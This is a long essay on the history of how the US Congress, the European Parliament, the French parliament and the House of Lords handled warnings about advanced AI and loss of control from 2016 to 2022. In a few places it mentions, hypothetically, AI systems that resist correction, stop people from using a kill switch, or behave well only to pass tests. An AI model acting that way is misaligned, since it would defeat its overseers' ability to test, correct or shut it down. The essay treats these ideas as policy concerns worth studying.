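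He wrote that some people thought it would be easy to make AGI act on its operators' values and others thought it unimaginably hard, "but no one knows for sure". He mentioned a method OpenAI had recently proposed, in which two AI systems debate a question so that a human judge can spot errors he or she would otherwise miss, and called it a proof of concept. He also warned that a military race towards AGI would push governments to use it before anybody had checked that it was safe.

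Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, asked how seriously to take the doomsday predictions and what could be done about them. Brockman said that thinking about AGI in 2018 was like thinking about the internet in the late 1950s. As he had before the Senate, he recalled that the internet's security had been neglected, and he said that events might unfold much faster with AGI. Persons advised members to be clear-eyed about the actual risks and not to be guided by science fiction. Veasey then asked about the *Malicious Use* report, and Brockman described hackers taking control of a fleet of driverless cars.

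Randy Weber, the Texas Republican who chaired the energy subcommittee, asked the three witnesses to answer yes or no to whether losing dominance in AI would put the United States in a really bad position. All three said yes. Brockman had just submitted a statement saying that the more adversarial the climate in which people create AGI, the worse the outcome is likely to be. A country can want to lead in AI and still cooperate on safety, but the witnesses could not explain that in a one-word answer.

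### Li's doomsday scenario

Fei-Fei Li, the third witness, directed Stanford's AI laboratory and was chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud. She spoke for AI4ALL, a charity she had co-founded to bring girls, students of colour and students from poorer families into AI. Li wanted researchers to build AI that understands people better and helps workers instead of replacing them, and to consider its effects on society. She said intensive care nurses spend hours typing notes that a voice assistant could take down.

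Elizabeth Esty, a Connecticut Democrat, asked about ethics and diversity. Li said that if people woke up in 20 years to find that AI's leaders and developers still lacked diversity, "that would be my doomsday scenario". She gave examples of harm that existing technology could cause, such as programs that recognise white men's faces better than other people's, and biased loan decisions. Brockman agreed with her about diversity, and his argument about AGI did not conflict with hers. But each member had only five minutes for questions, and most used them to ask about jobs, education, security or foreign competition.

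Li also said that AI was too important to be owned by private interests alone, and she asked for public research funding. Brockman gave some of the best evidence for her case when Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, asked how to help universities. Brockman said it was becoming hard for universities to compete at all, because companies paid far higher salaries and had the computers needed for the most ambitious research. If he was right, Congress would increasingly have to rely on companies to learn what AI could do.

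Foster reached a similar conclusion about Congress. He had stayed up late reading the *Malicious Use* report and told his colleagues that "it is real". Like Clark, he wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, and he asked whether any witness thought Congress had enough technical expertise.

### Clark's return in June 2019

By the time Clark next testified, OpenAI had put its own norms into practice. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any piece of text in fluent English. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published only a small version at first. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model that November.

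OpenAI had predicted in its charter that safety concerns would lead it to publish less, and Brockman had told the House in 2018 that developers were only beginning to discuss which systems were too powerful to share. He also said that the decision was "kind of up to each company". With GPT-2, OpenAI decided for itself how dangerous the model was, and outsiders could not fully test that judgement while the largest version stayed private. The release is a fair example of the caution Clark had recommended. It offers little evidence about loss of control, because the danger was what people might do with the text.

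On 13 June 2019 Clark appeared at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on deepfakes, the realistic fake videos and images he had warned about in his 2018 statement. On 26 June he testified at the House Science Committee's hearing *Artificial Intelligence: Societal and Ethical Implications* (2019). Other witnesses included Meredith Whittaker and Joy Buolamwini.

Both women were best known for studying AI that companies and governments already used. Whittaker had co-founded the AI Now Institute in New York, which studied AI's social effects and the power of the large companies that built it. Buolamwini had tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and found far more errors for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. She had measured the kind of bias that Li had described to the House a year earlier. In 2018, Clark had cited both AI Now and the study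 of bias as evidence that outside scrutiny could change how people used AI.

### Why OpenAI carried the subject

None of the witnesses at the 2016 Senate hearing or these four House hearings came from FHI, CSER, FLI, MIRI or the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley. Someone from those organisations may still have testified to Congress about loss of control between 2015 and 2022, because Congress held many other hearings on AI. The House Science Committee's *Trustworthy AI*, for example, records a September 2022 hearing on managing AI's risks.

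OpenAI was an attractive choice for a committee because it was American, had policy staff, and built systems that members had read about. Its witnesses could answer questions about jobs, hacking and China as well as AGI. A philosopher from Oxford could have given a fuller explanation of the argument that AI might cause human extinction, but would have had less to say about most of what the members wanted to know.

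One objection to this testimony is that OpenAI stood to gain from it. A laboratory that says its goal may be near looks more important to investors and recruits. OpenAI was a non-profit when its witnesses testified in 2018, but by June 2019 it had created a profit-making arm, and Microsoft invested in July. Several of OpenAI's requests would also have helped it directly. More doctoral students would have given it more people to hire, and government contests would have given its researchers problems to work on.

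The objection does not refute the evidence on compute, which other people could check. It also does not explain why Clark and Brockman asked the government to measure progress independently, which an exaggerating company would have had reason to avoid. Brockman also told Esty that decisions about AI's ethics and benefits should not rest "solely" with people like him.

Musk had told the governors that regulators should be able to make every AI company pause. Neither OpenAI witness proposed in 2018 that anyone outside the laboratory should have the power to stop it. OpenAI's charter promised to stand aside for a safer rival, but OpenAI would interpret that promise for itself. When Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, raised the idea of a new federal agency for AI, Brockman told him that the existing agencies were enough.

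## European parliaments, 2016–2022

On 31 May 2016, a week after Owen Cotton-Barratt gave evidence to the House of Commons, Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg socialist in the European Parliament, wrote a draft resolution on civil law and robots for the Parliament's legal affairs committee. In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, Delvaux (2016) warned that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". Unless people prepared for this, she wrote, they might lose the capacity to control AI, and perhaps also the capacity "to ensure the survival of the species".

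Cotton-Barratt had not mentioned extinction to the Commons, and when White House officials raised the idea in October 2016, they attributed it to science fiction. Delvaux stated it without attributing it to anyone else, but her draft was the work of one member. Her colleagues removed everything in the passage about control and survival before the whole Parliament voted in February 2017.

### What Delvaux asked for

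The European Parliament cannot propose laws, but it can ask the European Commission to do so. Its resolutions list reasons, each beginning with "whereas", followed by numbered requests. Delvaux's warning was one of the reasons, but she did not ask anyone to act on it directly in any of her 38 numbered paragraphs. She came closest when she asked for a law covering developments foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, with an update if robots became more autonomous than anyone could then predict.

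Most of the draft concerned who should pay when a robot causes damage. A victim would have to prove only that damage occurred and that the robot caused it. Producers would have to buy insurance, and a fund would pay when there was none. Delvaux also asked the Commission to study whether the most sophisticated robots should become "electronic persons" that could owe compensation, somewhat as a company can.

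One of her proposed liability rules could have worked against safety. The more a robot could learn and act for itself, the less responsibility other parties would have borne for what it did, so a manufacturer would have owed less for a machine that was harder to predict. Members reversed this in the adopted version, making a trainer's responsibility grow with the robot's autonomy.

The draft dealt with control mainly in its annex, a set of voluntary codes. Under these codes, designers should include "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", and robots should be able to undo their actions so that users could return to an earlier, safe stage of the work. These are sensible requirements for a robot that lifts hospital patients, but they don't help with a system that has a reason to stop people from using the switch. Stuart Armstrong was working on that problem at FHI.

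Delvaux also wrote that until robots became self-aware, "if ever", Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics had to apply to designers and operators, since nobody could convert the laws into machine code. Like Michael Wooldridge in the House of Lords the following year, she seems to have thought consciousness would be the deciding factor, but self-awareness would not make the laws any easier to program. The adopted resolution keeps the point about designers but drops the reference to self-awareness.

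### The experts behind the draft

The legal affairs committee had set up a working group on robotics and AI in January 2015, the same month FLI published its open letter. Delvaux, who chaired it, had taught classical literature before entering politics and becoming a minister. She told an interviewer that she was "not a scientist" (Weng, *A European perspective on robot law*). The group was meant to bring members together with specialists from many academic fields, according to the European Parliament's *Working Group on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*. In the draft, Delvaux acknowledged important contributions from experts but did not name them.

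Some of them spoke at a public hearing of the committee on 21 April 2016. Two of the speakers, Niel Bowerman and Olle Häggström, knew the argument about superintelligence well. Bowerman was assistant director of FHI. Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, had just published a book on the dangers of new technologies that takes Bostrom's reasoning seriously.

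EU Reporter's *Rise of the robots* quotes Häggström's comment to members about new technology: "these things might happen sooner than we think". Bowerman said that some advances in AI might be destabilising and that some nations might not adapt well. He wanted the EU to take a global view and set up frameworks that favoured stability, wellbeing and economic progress. The Future of Humanity Institute published the same remarks in its notice of his evidence. Bowerman's remarks fit a warning about unemployment or an arms race at least as well as one about machines escaping control. Both men may have said more than these quotations show.

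The lawyers at the hearing made more specific points. Pawel Kwiatkowski, from a Warsaw law firm, asked whether a robot could express the intention needed to make a contract. Andrea Bertolini of the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa wanted a European robotics agency to develop technical standards. He also presented his research on liability and risk management, according to the Europe Regulates Robotics Summer School's *Dr. Bertolini's presentation on the Regulation of Robotics* (2016).

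Delvaux's draft appeared forty days later, with a proposal for a European agency and pages of liability rules. Its passage on human survival probably owed something to Häggström or Bowerman, since this was their subject and no one else's at the hearing, but she could equally have met the idea in the press. Her own remarks that day were about drones already in use and self-driving cars that would soon be on the roads, for which she had "immediate proposals".

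In October the committee invited members of national parliaments to a workshop in Brussels. The draft programme set aside 55 minutes for the question "Will artificial intelligence bring in utopia or destruction?" The session was to open with a speech on AI as a threat to human development, but the organisers had not yet found a speaker for it. Francesca Rossi of IBM would then discuss how to maximise the benefits of AI, and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London would discuss common regulation and values. The programme lists both as signatories of FLI's open letter, apparently as a qualification.

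### How the warning shrank

Members of the legal affairs committee tabled their amendments to the draft later that month. The European Parliament published five that concerned Delvaux's warning, and none included a reason for the change.

| Who asked | Change to the warning |
|---|---|
| Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg | Delete it |
| Axel Voss | End it after the statement that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity |
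| Angel Dzhambazki | Say that the danger might come "at some future point" if nobody monitored AI closely |
| Notis Marias | Say that AI could surpass people "to some degree" |
| Mady Delvaux | Replace "within the space of a few decades" with "in a long-term perspective" |

Schaake, Kallas and van Miltenburg were liberals, and Voss was a German Christian Democrat. Dzhambazki, Marias and Delvaux would have softened the warning but kept the references to control and survival.

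The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, adopted on 16 February 2017, states only that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". This wording appears to combine Voss's cut with Delvaux's new timeframe. Delvaux's change was easy to defend, because the surveys that specialists relied on were weak evidence for any particular decade. Voss's cut removed the reason for mentioning the subject, which was that AI of this kind might be dangerous and that people should prepare for it.

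Elsewhere, however, the members strengthened the resolution. They added that it was essential to guarantee that people "have control over intelligent machines at all times". Delvaux had asked for research programmes with a way of checking results in the short term, but the adopted text asks governments and the Commission to encourage research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities" and to start a public dialogue as soon as possible. FHI and CSER could have welcomed both changes, though the one about control is in the same paragraph as a warning that children and elderly people might become attached to robots.

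The members also insisted that it must always be possible to reduce an AI system's computations to a form people can understand. Cotton-Barratt had told the Commons that nobody understood how AlphaGo thought about the game of Go, so AlphaGo would not have met this requirement. The members did not explain how developers could make such systems meet it.

The European Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives the vote as 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions, while Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* gives 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions. Delvaux was unhappy despite the large majority, and blamed a "coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate". She had suggested that governments seriously consider a general basic income because robots and AI might affect the labour market, but members rejected this. They also weakened her call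 for a European agency into a request that the Commission consider one. Agence Europe reported her anger at the many amendments, but no complaint about the shortened sentence on AI.

### The French science office, March 2017

Jean-Yves Le Déaut, a member of the French National Assembly, was scheduled to speak about AI and human rights at the Brussels workshop. He also chaired the French parliament's office for evaluating scientific and technological choices, whose members come from both houses. A month after the vote on Delvaux's resolution, the office adopted a report that treated fear of AI as a problem in its own right.

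The economic affairs committee of the French Senate had requested the report in February 2016. Claude de Ganay, a conservative deputy, and Dominique Gillot, a socialist senator, wrote it. They interviewed people in France and abroad, held a day of public hearings at the Senate in January 2017, and studied Delvaux's proposals, the White House reports and the Commons report. The office approved their text unanimously.

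De Ganay and Gillot (2017), in *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée*, argued for AI that is controlled, useful and "demystified". They wrote that AI entered public debate with FLI's open letter of January 2015, which by their count 700 researchers and entrepreneurs had signed. They found it striking that no serious argument supported the letter's warning of a "malicious" drift in AI, and wrote that this unproven warning had nonetheless strengthened irrational fears.

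This is a poor description of the letter, which asked for research and did not predict that machines would become malicious. The case for worrying about loss of control does not depend on malice either, as Bostrom's pi example shows. The rapporteurs were right that a short letter with famous signatures is not an argument, but its signatories had attached a longer document on research priorities that gave reasons for studying control, and Bostrom had set out his reasoning in a book.

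Their chapter on scientific questions covers superintelligence in about seven pages, under the name "singularity", which they describe as the passage from weak AI to strong AI. In the first heading they accept that it may be a long-term risk, and in the next they call the idea a dystopian prophecy that nobody can prove scientifically. That is correct, because nobody can run an experiment on a machine that does not exist, but for the same reason nobody can prove that such a machine would be safe. Governments also act on unproven dangers in other fields, and Delvaux's resolution had called for safety evaluations of AI "in compliance with the precautionary principle", under which a lack of proof does not justify inaction.

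The rapporteurs' concern for French research helps to explain their attitude. They thought France underestimated its strengths in AI and risked falling behind in a field dominated by American companies and potentially by Chinese ones. They listed catastrophic images of AI among the constraints on researchers, who needed public acceptance. If such images deprived France of funding or recruits, unfounded warnings did harm. This possible harm to research, however, has no bearing on whether the warnings were unfounded.

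The first of the parliamentary office's 15 proposals was to avoid excessive legal constraints on AI research, and the second was to promote safe, transparent and fair systems. The rapporteurs also wanted a national institute for the ethics of AI to lead public debate. In their last proposal, they called for vigilance about spectacular and alarmist uses of the idea of AI. FLI, by contrast, wanted governments to monitor the technology more closely.

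### The AI Act and general-purpose systems

The European Parliament set up a special committee on AI in June 2020 and made Axel Voss its rapporteur. In 2016 he had asked to cut the reference to loss of control from Delvaux's sentence. The Parliament adopted the committee's report in May 2022, but like Delvaux's resolution, it was not binding. The Commission had already proposed a binding law, the AI Act, in April 2021.

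The Commission modelled the Act on the rules for products such as lifts and toys, which require manufacturers to show that a product is safe before selling it. The Act would ban a few uses of AI. For a list of "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who receives credit, providers would have to manage risks, document the system and make sure that people could oversee it. For most other uses, they would have few duties or none. The rules that applied to a system depended on its intended purpose, meaning the use for which its provider sold it.

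A system that can do many things has no single intended purpose. Suppose a large company sells a language model that answers questions, translates and summarises, and a small firm adapts it to rank job applicants. Ranking applicants is on the high-risk list, so the small firm has to show that the model is accurate and unbiased. But it did not train the model, has never seen the training data and may be unable to correct any faults it finds. The large company could do all of this, but it doesn't have to, because the model it sold is not on the list.

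FLI asked lawmakers to close this gap by placing duties on the developers of general-purpose AI. It argued that a flaw in one widely used model would reach every product built on it, and that only the developer could find and repair the flaw. In 2022 Anthony Aguirre and colleagues proposed defining such systems as those that can accomplish a range of distinct tasks, including some they were not specifically trained for.

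A member who had never heard of Bostrom could accept all of this. It also served FLI's older concern about AGI, the technology it feared most. A law organised by intended purpose would cover AGI least well, because AGI would be the most general system of all. Once the law covered general-purpose systems, later rules for more capable ones could build on it. The request was much easier to act on than those Bostrom had made to diplomats in New York, because the Act was already under negotiation and a sympathetic government could propose the wording.

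FLI had found a way to bring the developers of the most capable systems under the law, but not to make them solve the control problem. The duties were meant to protect people's health, safety and rights when somebody used a product, and a developer could meet them with good records and tests for bias without asking whether a future system might resist correction.

The governments of EU member states negotiate laws in the Council and take turns chairing it. In November 2021 Slovenia, then the chair, proposed that selling a general-purpose system should not by itself bring a company under the Act. Under this proposal, anyone who gave the system a high-risk purpose would take on the provider's duties. In May 2022 France, the next chair, proposed instead that some of the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems that others might use for high-risk purposes.

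Technology companies objected that a developer cannot foresee every use of a general system, and that the customer who chooses a use should be responsible for it. US officials raised similar objections that autumn. The companies had a point, since nobody can test a product for an unlimited number of purposes. But the customer in the job application example cannot test the system properly either, so it makes more sense to hold each company responsible for what it can inspect and change than to put every duty on the last company in the chain.

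OpenAI was among those that objected, arguing in a paper it sent to EU officials in September 2022 that its language model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, though people could use its abilities in high-risk ways. This is consistent with Greg Brockman's 2018 testimony to the US House, in which he warned about AGI rather than existing models. It also shows how OpenAI's commercial interest affected its advice once a legislature was drafting rules that would bind the company.

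The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ministers included general-purpose systems but left the Commission to decide later, after consultation and a study of the likely costs, how the high-risk requirements should apply to them. A developer could also avoid the requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith. That exemption suits a company that sells a translation tool, but instructions do not limit what a very capable system can do.

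The Act also needed the Parliament's agreement, and at the end of the year the Parliament was still working through more than 3,000 amendments. The Act now in force places duties on developers of general-purpose models.

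## Commissions on national security and extreme risk, 2018–2022

In August 2018, two months after Greg Brockman testified to the House about AGI, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in its annual defence law. In October 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the House of Lords appointed a committee on risk planning. People who had worked on existential risk took part in both. The American commissioners treated advanced AI mainly as a technology that the United States had to master before China did, while the peers treated it as one of many risks to a country that depends on fragile systems.

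### The American commissioners

According to NSCAI's *The Final Report*, Congress asked the commission for ways to "advance the development of artificial intelligence, machine learning, and associated technologies" for national security. Ylli Bajraktari, who ran the commission's staff, wrote in his *Letter from the Executive Director* that the mission was to maintain the American advantage in AI. Under this mandate, a commissioner could argue for safeguards but hardly for the slower pace that Bostrom had hinted at to the House of Lords in 2014.

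Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the 15-member commission. Its members included three of the four witnesses from Senator Cruz's 2016 hearing: Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore, who had since moved to Google, and Steve Chien of NASA. Brockman, the fourth witness, was not a member. Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Safra Catz of Oracle also served. Their companies sold computing services to the government, or hoped to, and would gain if the government spent more on AI.

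Jason Matheny was the commissioner closest to the existential-risk organisations. He had worked with FHI, and in 2007 he argued in a paper that even a small reduction in the risk of human extinction could be worth its cost. He later ran the research agency of the US intelligence services. In 2019 he founded a policy centre at Georgetown University, mostly with money from Open Philanthropy, which was also FHI's main funder. At least one commissioner therefore knew Bostrom's argument thoroughly.

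It is hard to say what Matheny did with that knowledge. The commissioners worked largely in private until a federal judge ruled in 2020 that open-meeting rules applied to them, and a joint report doesn't show who wanted which sentence. VentureBeat reported that Schmidt called the result a distillation of "hundreds and hundreds of experts in technology and policy and ethics". With so many contributors, a recommendation that resembles a safety researcher's request could easily have come from someone else.

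### Competition with China

The commissioners delivered their final report, of more than 700 pages, in March 2021. FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* presents the need for the Defense Department to field AI quickly as the report's main message. Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report* describes a strategy with two pillars, defending America against AI-related threats and winning the technology competition, and a goal of being "AI-ready by 2025". The commissioners wanted Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, nearly thirty times the $1.1 billion that Brockman had cited to the Senate for 2015. They also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in making chips.

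None of these recommendations depended on AGI, since a plan for 2025 had little need of it. The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* opens by saying that AI is not a single breakthrough "like a bat-wing stealth bomber", and that the race for it is unlike the race to the moon. On this view, a country wins by putting many useful systems to work sooner than its rivals. Bostrom argued instead that one system might become capable enough to decide the outcome for everyone, including the country that built it.

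Later American reports in the same tradition did put AGI first, but as something to compete for. In November 2024, according to MeriTalk, another congressional commission's top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Schmidt had by then founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) to continue NSCAI's work. SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025) describes an intense contest with China and judges China better organised than the United States in national ambition, adoption and infrastructure.

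### Reliability and strategic stability

The commissioners took up much of the safety organisations' research programme in a chapter on "justified confidence" in AI systems. They asked for more federal research on robustness, better testing at the Pentagon, and standards and measures from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Jack Clark had suggested to the House in 2018 that the institute might lead the government's measurement of AI.

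The commission had good reason to listen to the case for testing. A commander who can't tell whether a system will work won't use it, and one who trusts it too much may get people killed. Testing therefore helped the armed forces adopt AI, which Congress had asked the commission to promote. People could support testing whether or not they believed in superintelligence.

A reliability test compares what a system does with what its makers specified. It won't reveal that they specified the wrong thing, which was Stuart Russell's main worry, or that a capable system is behaving well only to pass the test, which was Bostrom's. This hardly mattered for the target-recognition software of 2021, but a good test result for the kind of system Bostrom had in mind could create the confidence he thought unjustified.

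The commissioners raised a military counterpart to the safety organisations' warning about races. They worried that the automated systems of two opposing forces might escalate a crisis before their leaders could intervene. They wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, to seek the same commitment from Russia and China, and to discuss with both how AI affects stability in a crisis. Even an official who cares only about winning has reason to want these measures, because an enemy's badly tested system could start a war that nobody intended.

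These proposals limited how states use AI in war but not how fast American companies develop it. The commissioners also opposed the global ban on autonomous weapons that Russell had campaigned for in Geneva, because they doubted that anyone could verify it or that Russia and China would comply. They were probably right about verification, since a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. But almost any agreement to restrain advanced AI would have the same problem, so a country that waits for perfect verification before agreeing to one will keep racing to develop the technology.

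### How the Lords inquiry began

Martin Rees of CSER played a large part in creating the British inquiry. Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired it, told the House of Lords (2023) that the country's poor preparation for Covid had led Rees "to approach the powers that be" and suggest a special committee. Officials had ranked a pandemic among the gravest risks, but they expected influenza. The government had estimated in its published register that a new infectious disease such as a coronavirus could cause up to 100 deaths.

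The House of Lords committee had 12 members, including Rees. It took evidence from 85 people in 29 sessions and received 99 written submissions, according to its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). It chose AI as one of its case studies, along with biosecurity, infrastructure, and the nuclear, oil and gas industries.

Two of the 85, Piers Millett and Cassidy Nelson, came from FHI, and both specialised in biological risk. That suited an inquiry held during a pandemic, but it meant that the peers did not hear in person from anyone at FHI who worked on superintelligence, the concern for which the institute was best known.

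### The session of 13 January 2021

The members discussed AI at an online session on technology. The witnesses were Simon Beard of CSER, Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre, Caroline Gorski of the engine maker Rolls-Royce, and John Thornhill, innovation editor of the *Financial Times*. Much of the conversation was about disinformation, because a crowd had stormed the US Capitol the week before.

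Beard warned the peers that he would sound "a bit like a doom-monger", but said they had asked for an expert in existential risk. He then discussed farming technology, on which the food supply depends, and electricity generation, which was driving climate change. He didn't want the committee to focus on computers just because they sounded frightening. In the transcript, the House of Lords' *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning* (2021), he does not say that AI might escape control.

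Lord O'Shaughnessy came closest to asking for a ranking when he asked which significant or urgent technological risks were missing from the National Security Risk Assessment, the classified list on which officials score each danger by likelihood and impact. Cave replied that it was a mistake to place AI beside flooding on such a list. He asked the members to imagine a committee considering the steam engine 200 years earlier. It might have made rules about exploding boilers and hands caught in gears, but missed rapid urbanisation, industrial warfare and the rise of communism.

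Cave proposed starting from the outcomes a country wants to avoid, such as civil unrest or the collapse of critical infrastructure, and asking how technology might make each more likely. For example, driverless lorries might put truck drivers and the staff of roadside diners out of work, and online disinformation might then turn their anger into unrest. Separate entries for automation and disinformation would not show this connection. His approach would also let every government department contribute what it knew, whereas the existing system assigned each risk to one department.

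Beard used the pandemic to make a similar argument. Britain's biosecurity strategy had recommended general preparations that would help against many diseases, such as stockpiling protective equipment and investing in laboratories. Planners had instead picked influenza as "public enemy number one". Neither Beard nor Cave said whether AI was a greater danger than a pandemic, and no member asked them directly.

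Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, had published such a ranking the year before in his book *The Precipice*. He estimated that unaligned AI had a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, engineered pandemics one in thirty, and natural pandemics one in ten thousand. These were his own judgements, and critics thought the first two far too high. But a member who knew of them would have had good reason to ask the Cambridge witnesses whether they agreed.

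Cave's approach works well for unemployment or disinformation, which cause harm through other problems, but less well for loss of control. If a capable system resists correction, the remedy lies in how engineers build it, which a department that plans for power cuts has no reason to consider.

### What the members asked about AI

When Lord Triesman asked how well people understood AI, Cave described a survey of about 1,000 people that his centre had run with the BBC. Around 40 per cent gave a fairly accurate description of AI, 25 per cent mentioned robots, and 12 per cent gave an emotional answer such as "Scary robots". He said that the AI of the day was much closer to what people used to call big data than to *The Terminator*. He thought too much fear was itself a risk, because it could put people off beneficial uses of AI such as better medical diagnosis.

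Thornhill then made the session's only reference to existential risk from AI. He said that experts disagreed about it, with Russell at one end and the roboticist Rodney Brooks at the other, and that reporters tended not to convey this range of views. He did not explain why Russell was worried. Rees, who asked the next question, was better placed than any other member to pursue the point, but he asked whether AI would lead to an arms race between cyberattackers and defenders.

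Beard answered that this race had been going on for 30 or 40 years, and that AI was making it easier to exploit the weakest part of any system, its human users. He added that educating the public about AI was like teaching everybody quantum mechanics in 1930, when physicists were still working it out. His comparison was a fair warning against confident claims about AI, including claims that the danger was remote.

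Beard said that some trained people could make very good predictions about 12 months ahead, but that there was no real evidence that anyone did better than anyone else beyond that. If so, neither Ord's estimates nor a minister's assurance that AGI is decades away deserves much trust. Beard proposed looking further ahead anyway, by gathering people with different knowledge and comparing their views through a structured, public process. CSER had found that the Ministry of Defence assessed the risks of new technology when buying it, but only under current conditions, without considering what other technology the purchase would have to work with 10, 20 or 30 years later.

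Gorski, speaking about industrial software, made the distinction most relevant to alignment. Rolls-Royce had developed checks for AI that inspects engine parts. The checks could show that an algorithm was trustworthy, by which she meant that it kept behaving as its developers expected. But she pointed out that an algorithm could do "appalling things" exactly as programmed, so fairness and safety needed separate attention. The same objection applies to the American commissioners' tests of reliability.

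Beard wanted engineers to treat safety as an ordinary part of building AI. Asked for a single recommendation, he said that his father had built bridges and never called them "non-collapsing bridges". Lord Mair, a civil engineer, agreed.

### Rees's two roles

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had unusual access to this inquiry. Its founder, Rees, had suggested the committee and sat on it, and two other members, Lord Browne and Lord Triesman, were visiting researchers at the centre. CSER's notice about the inquiry mentioned Rees and Browne alongside the oral evidence of Beard and of the centre's executive director, Catherine Rhodes, who spoke on biosecurity. *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, a long submission from the centre by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, explained how it defined extreme risks, including existential ones.

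The members declared these interests, and other peers had ties to insurers, defence companies and builders. A committee without such people would know much less about risk. But Beard was giving evidence to his own centre's founder, and Thornhill began the session by recommending Rees's book *On the Future* as the starting point for any discussion. Where the committee agreed with CSER, its agreement was therefore weak evidence that the centre's views had passed independent scrutiny.

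Support for planning further ahead also came from outside CSER. The government's chief scientific adviser, Sir Patrick Vallance, told the committee that anyone who takes a two-year outlook gets "the wrong answer", and several witnesses from outside the existential-risk organisations criticised the same short horizon. There is little sign that Rees used his position to promote his centre's concerns about AI. He had said more about machines outthinking people in the 2018 Lords debate than he did in his questions at this session.

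### The report and its treatment of AI

Ord sent the committee his own proposal, *Three lines of defence*, which recommended a structure he described as best practice in industry. In the usual version, each department manages its own risks, a central risk office checks the departments, and an independent body audits them all. The peers recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer, with a council of outside experts to challenge it. This closely resembles Ord's proposal, but the idea may have come from elsewhere, since banks and insurers had used such arrangements for years and the committee heard from many insurers.

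Ord had also advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office, according to *Future Proof* (Ord and Mercer 2021), a report on extreme risks published during the inquiry. In July 2021 Penny Mordaunt, the minister responsible for the risk register, said that the government needed to follow FHI's work to understand "the prospects of humanity against AI", among other dangers. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* quotes her remark with approval. Mordaunt had given evidence to the committee, but she made the remark five months before it reported, so she did not get the idea from its conclusions.

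The peers published their report on 3 December 2021. In the summary, they warned about people maliciously using technologies "which could be used for good or ill", a description that fits genetic engineering as well as AI. They didn't mention AI there by name. The report has boxes on climate change, severe space weather, biological security, a volcanic eruption and a damaged reservoir, but none on AI.

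The peers accepted more of the witnesses' ideas about method. They wanted the National Security Risk Assessment to focus on the common consequences of emergencies, much as Cave had advised, with a short additional list of very grave risks. They also wanted the government to publish most of the assessment, as Beard had urged. They recommended extending its horizon from two years to five, assessing fast-changing risks more often, and adding a 15-year assessment for slow, unlikely or especially serious risks. Other witnesses had asked for much of this too. The 15-year assessment would have reached 2036, four years before the median date for human-level AI in Bostrom's surveys.

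The peers' main conclusion was that "generalised resilience" was the right response to unpredictable danger. This is sound advice for floods, power cuts and most pandemics, because a country with spare capacity and trained people can recover from a shock it did not foresee. But recovery from extinction is impossible, so if advanced AI could cause it, the useful work has to happen beforehand, and stockpiles and emergency exercises contribute very little.

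### The government's reply

Arbuthnot told the Lords in January 2023 that the government had accepted the vast majority of the recommendations in principle and rejected two. Lord Berkeley took this acceptance to mean "we'll talk about it a bit more and not do a great deal". In a new resilience framework published in December 2022, ministers had promised a head of resilience, an annual statement to Parliament and a training academy, but made no clear commitment to a chief risk officer.

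In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), Rees spoke about engineered viruses, cyberattacks, failing infrastructure and accidental nuclear war, while Lord Clement-Jones raised AGI. He named it alongside climate change as a "generational" risk for which planning was inadequate. Five years earlier, his own committee on AI had given superintelligence one sentence of its summary. He said he had joined the risk planning committee partly because of Rees's writing, hoping to deal with existential risks from technologies such as AI, but had found that officials rarely thought more than two years ahead. He asked ministers why they would not commit to looking more than five years ahead.

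### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The US Congress adopted a longer time horizon. In June 2022, Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, who had been the senior Democrat at Cruz's 2016 hearing, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. Congress added the measure to its annual defence law, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2022.

The Act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It requires the Department of Homeland Security to report to Congress within a year, and every ten years after that, with expert estimates of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. Where feasible, the estimates must give the likelihood and consequences of each threat separately. The department must also plan how to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe.

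The list of threats includes pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes and sudden changes in the climate. AI falls under a broader category, threats from "the use and development of emerging technologies", whether intentional or accidental. This category therefore covers AI systems that cause unintended harm, whereas the British summary mentioned only malicious use. The Act places no duty on AI developers, and an official could comply with it by reporting that experts disagree widely about AI.

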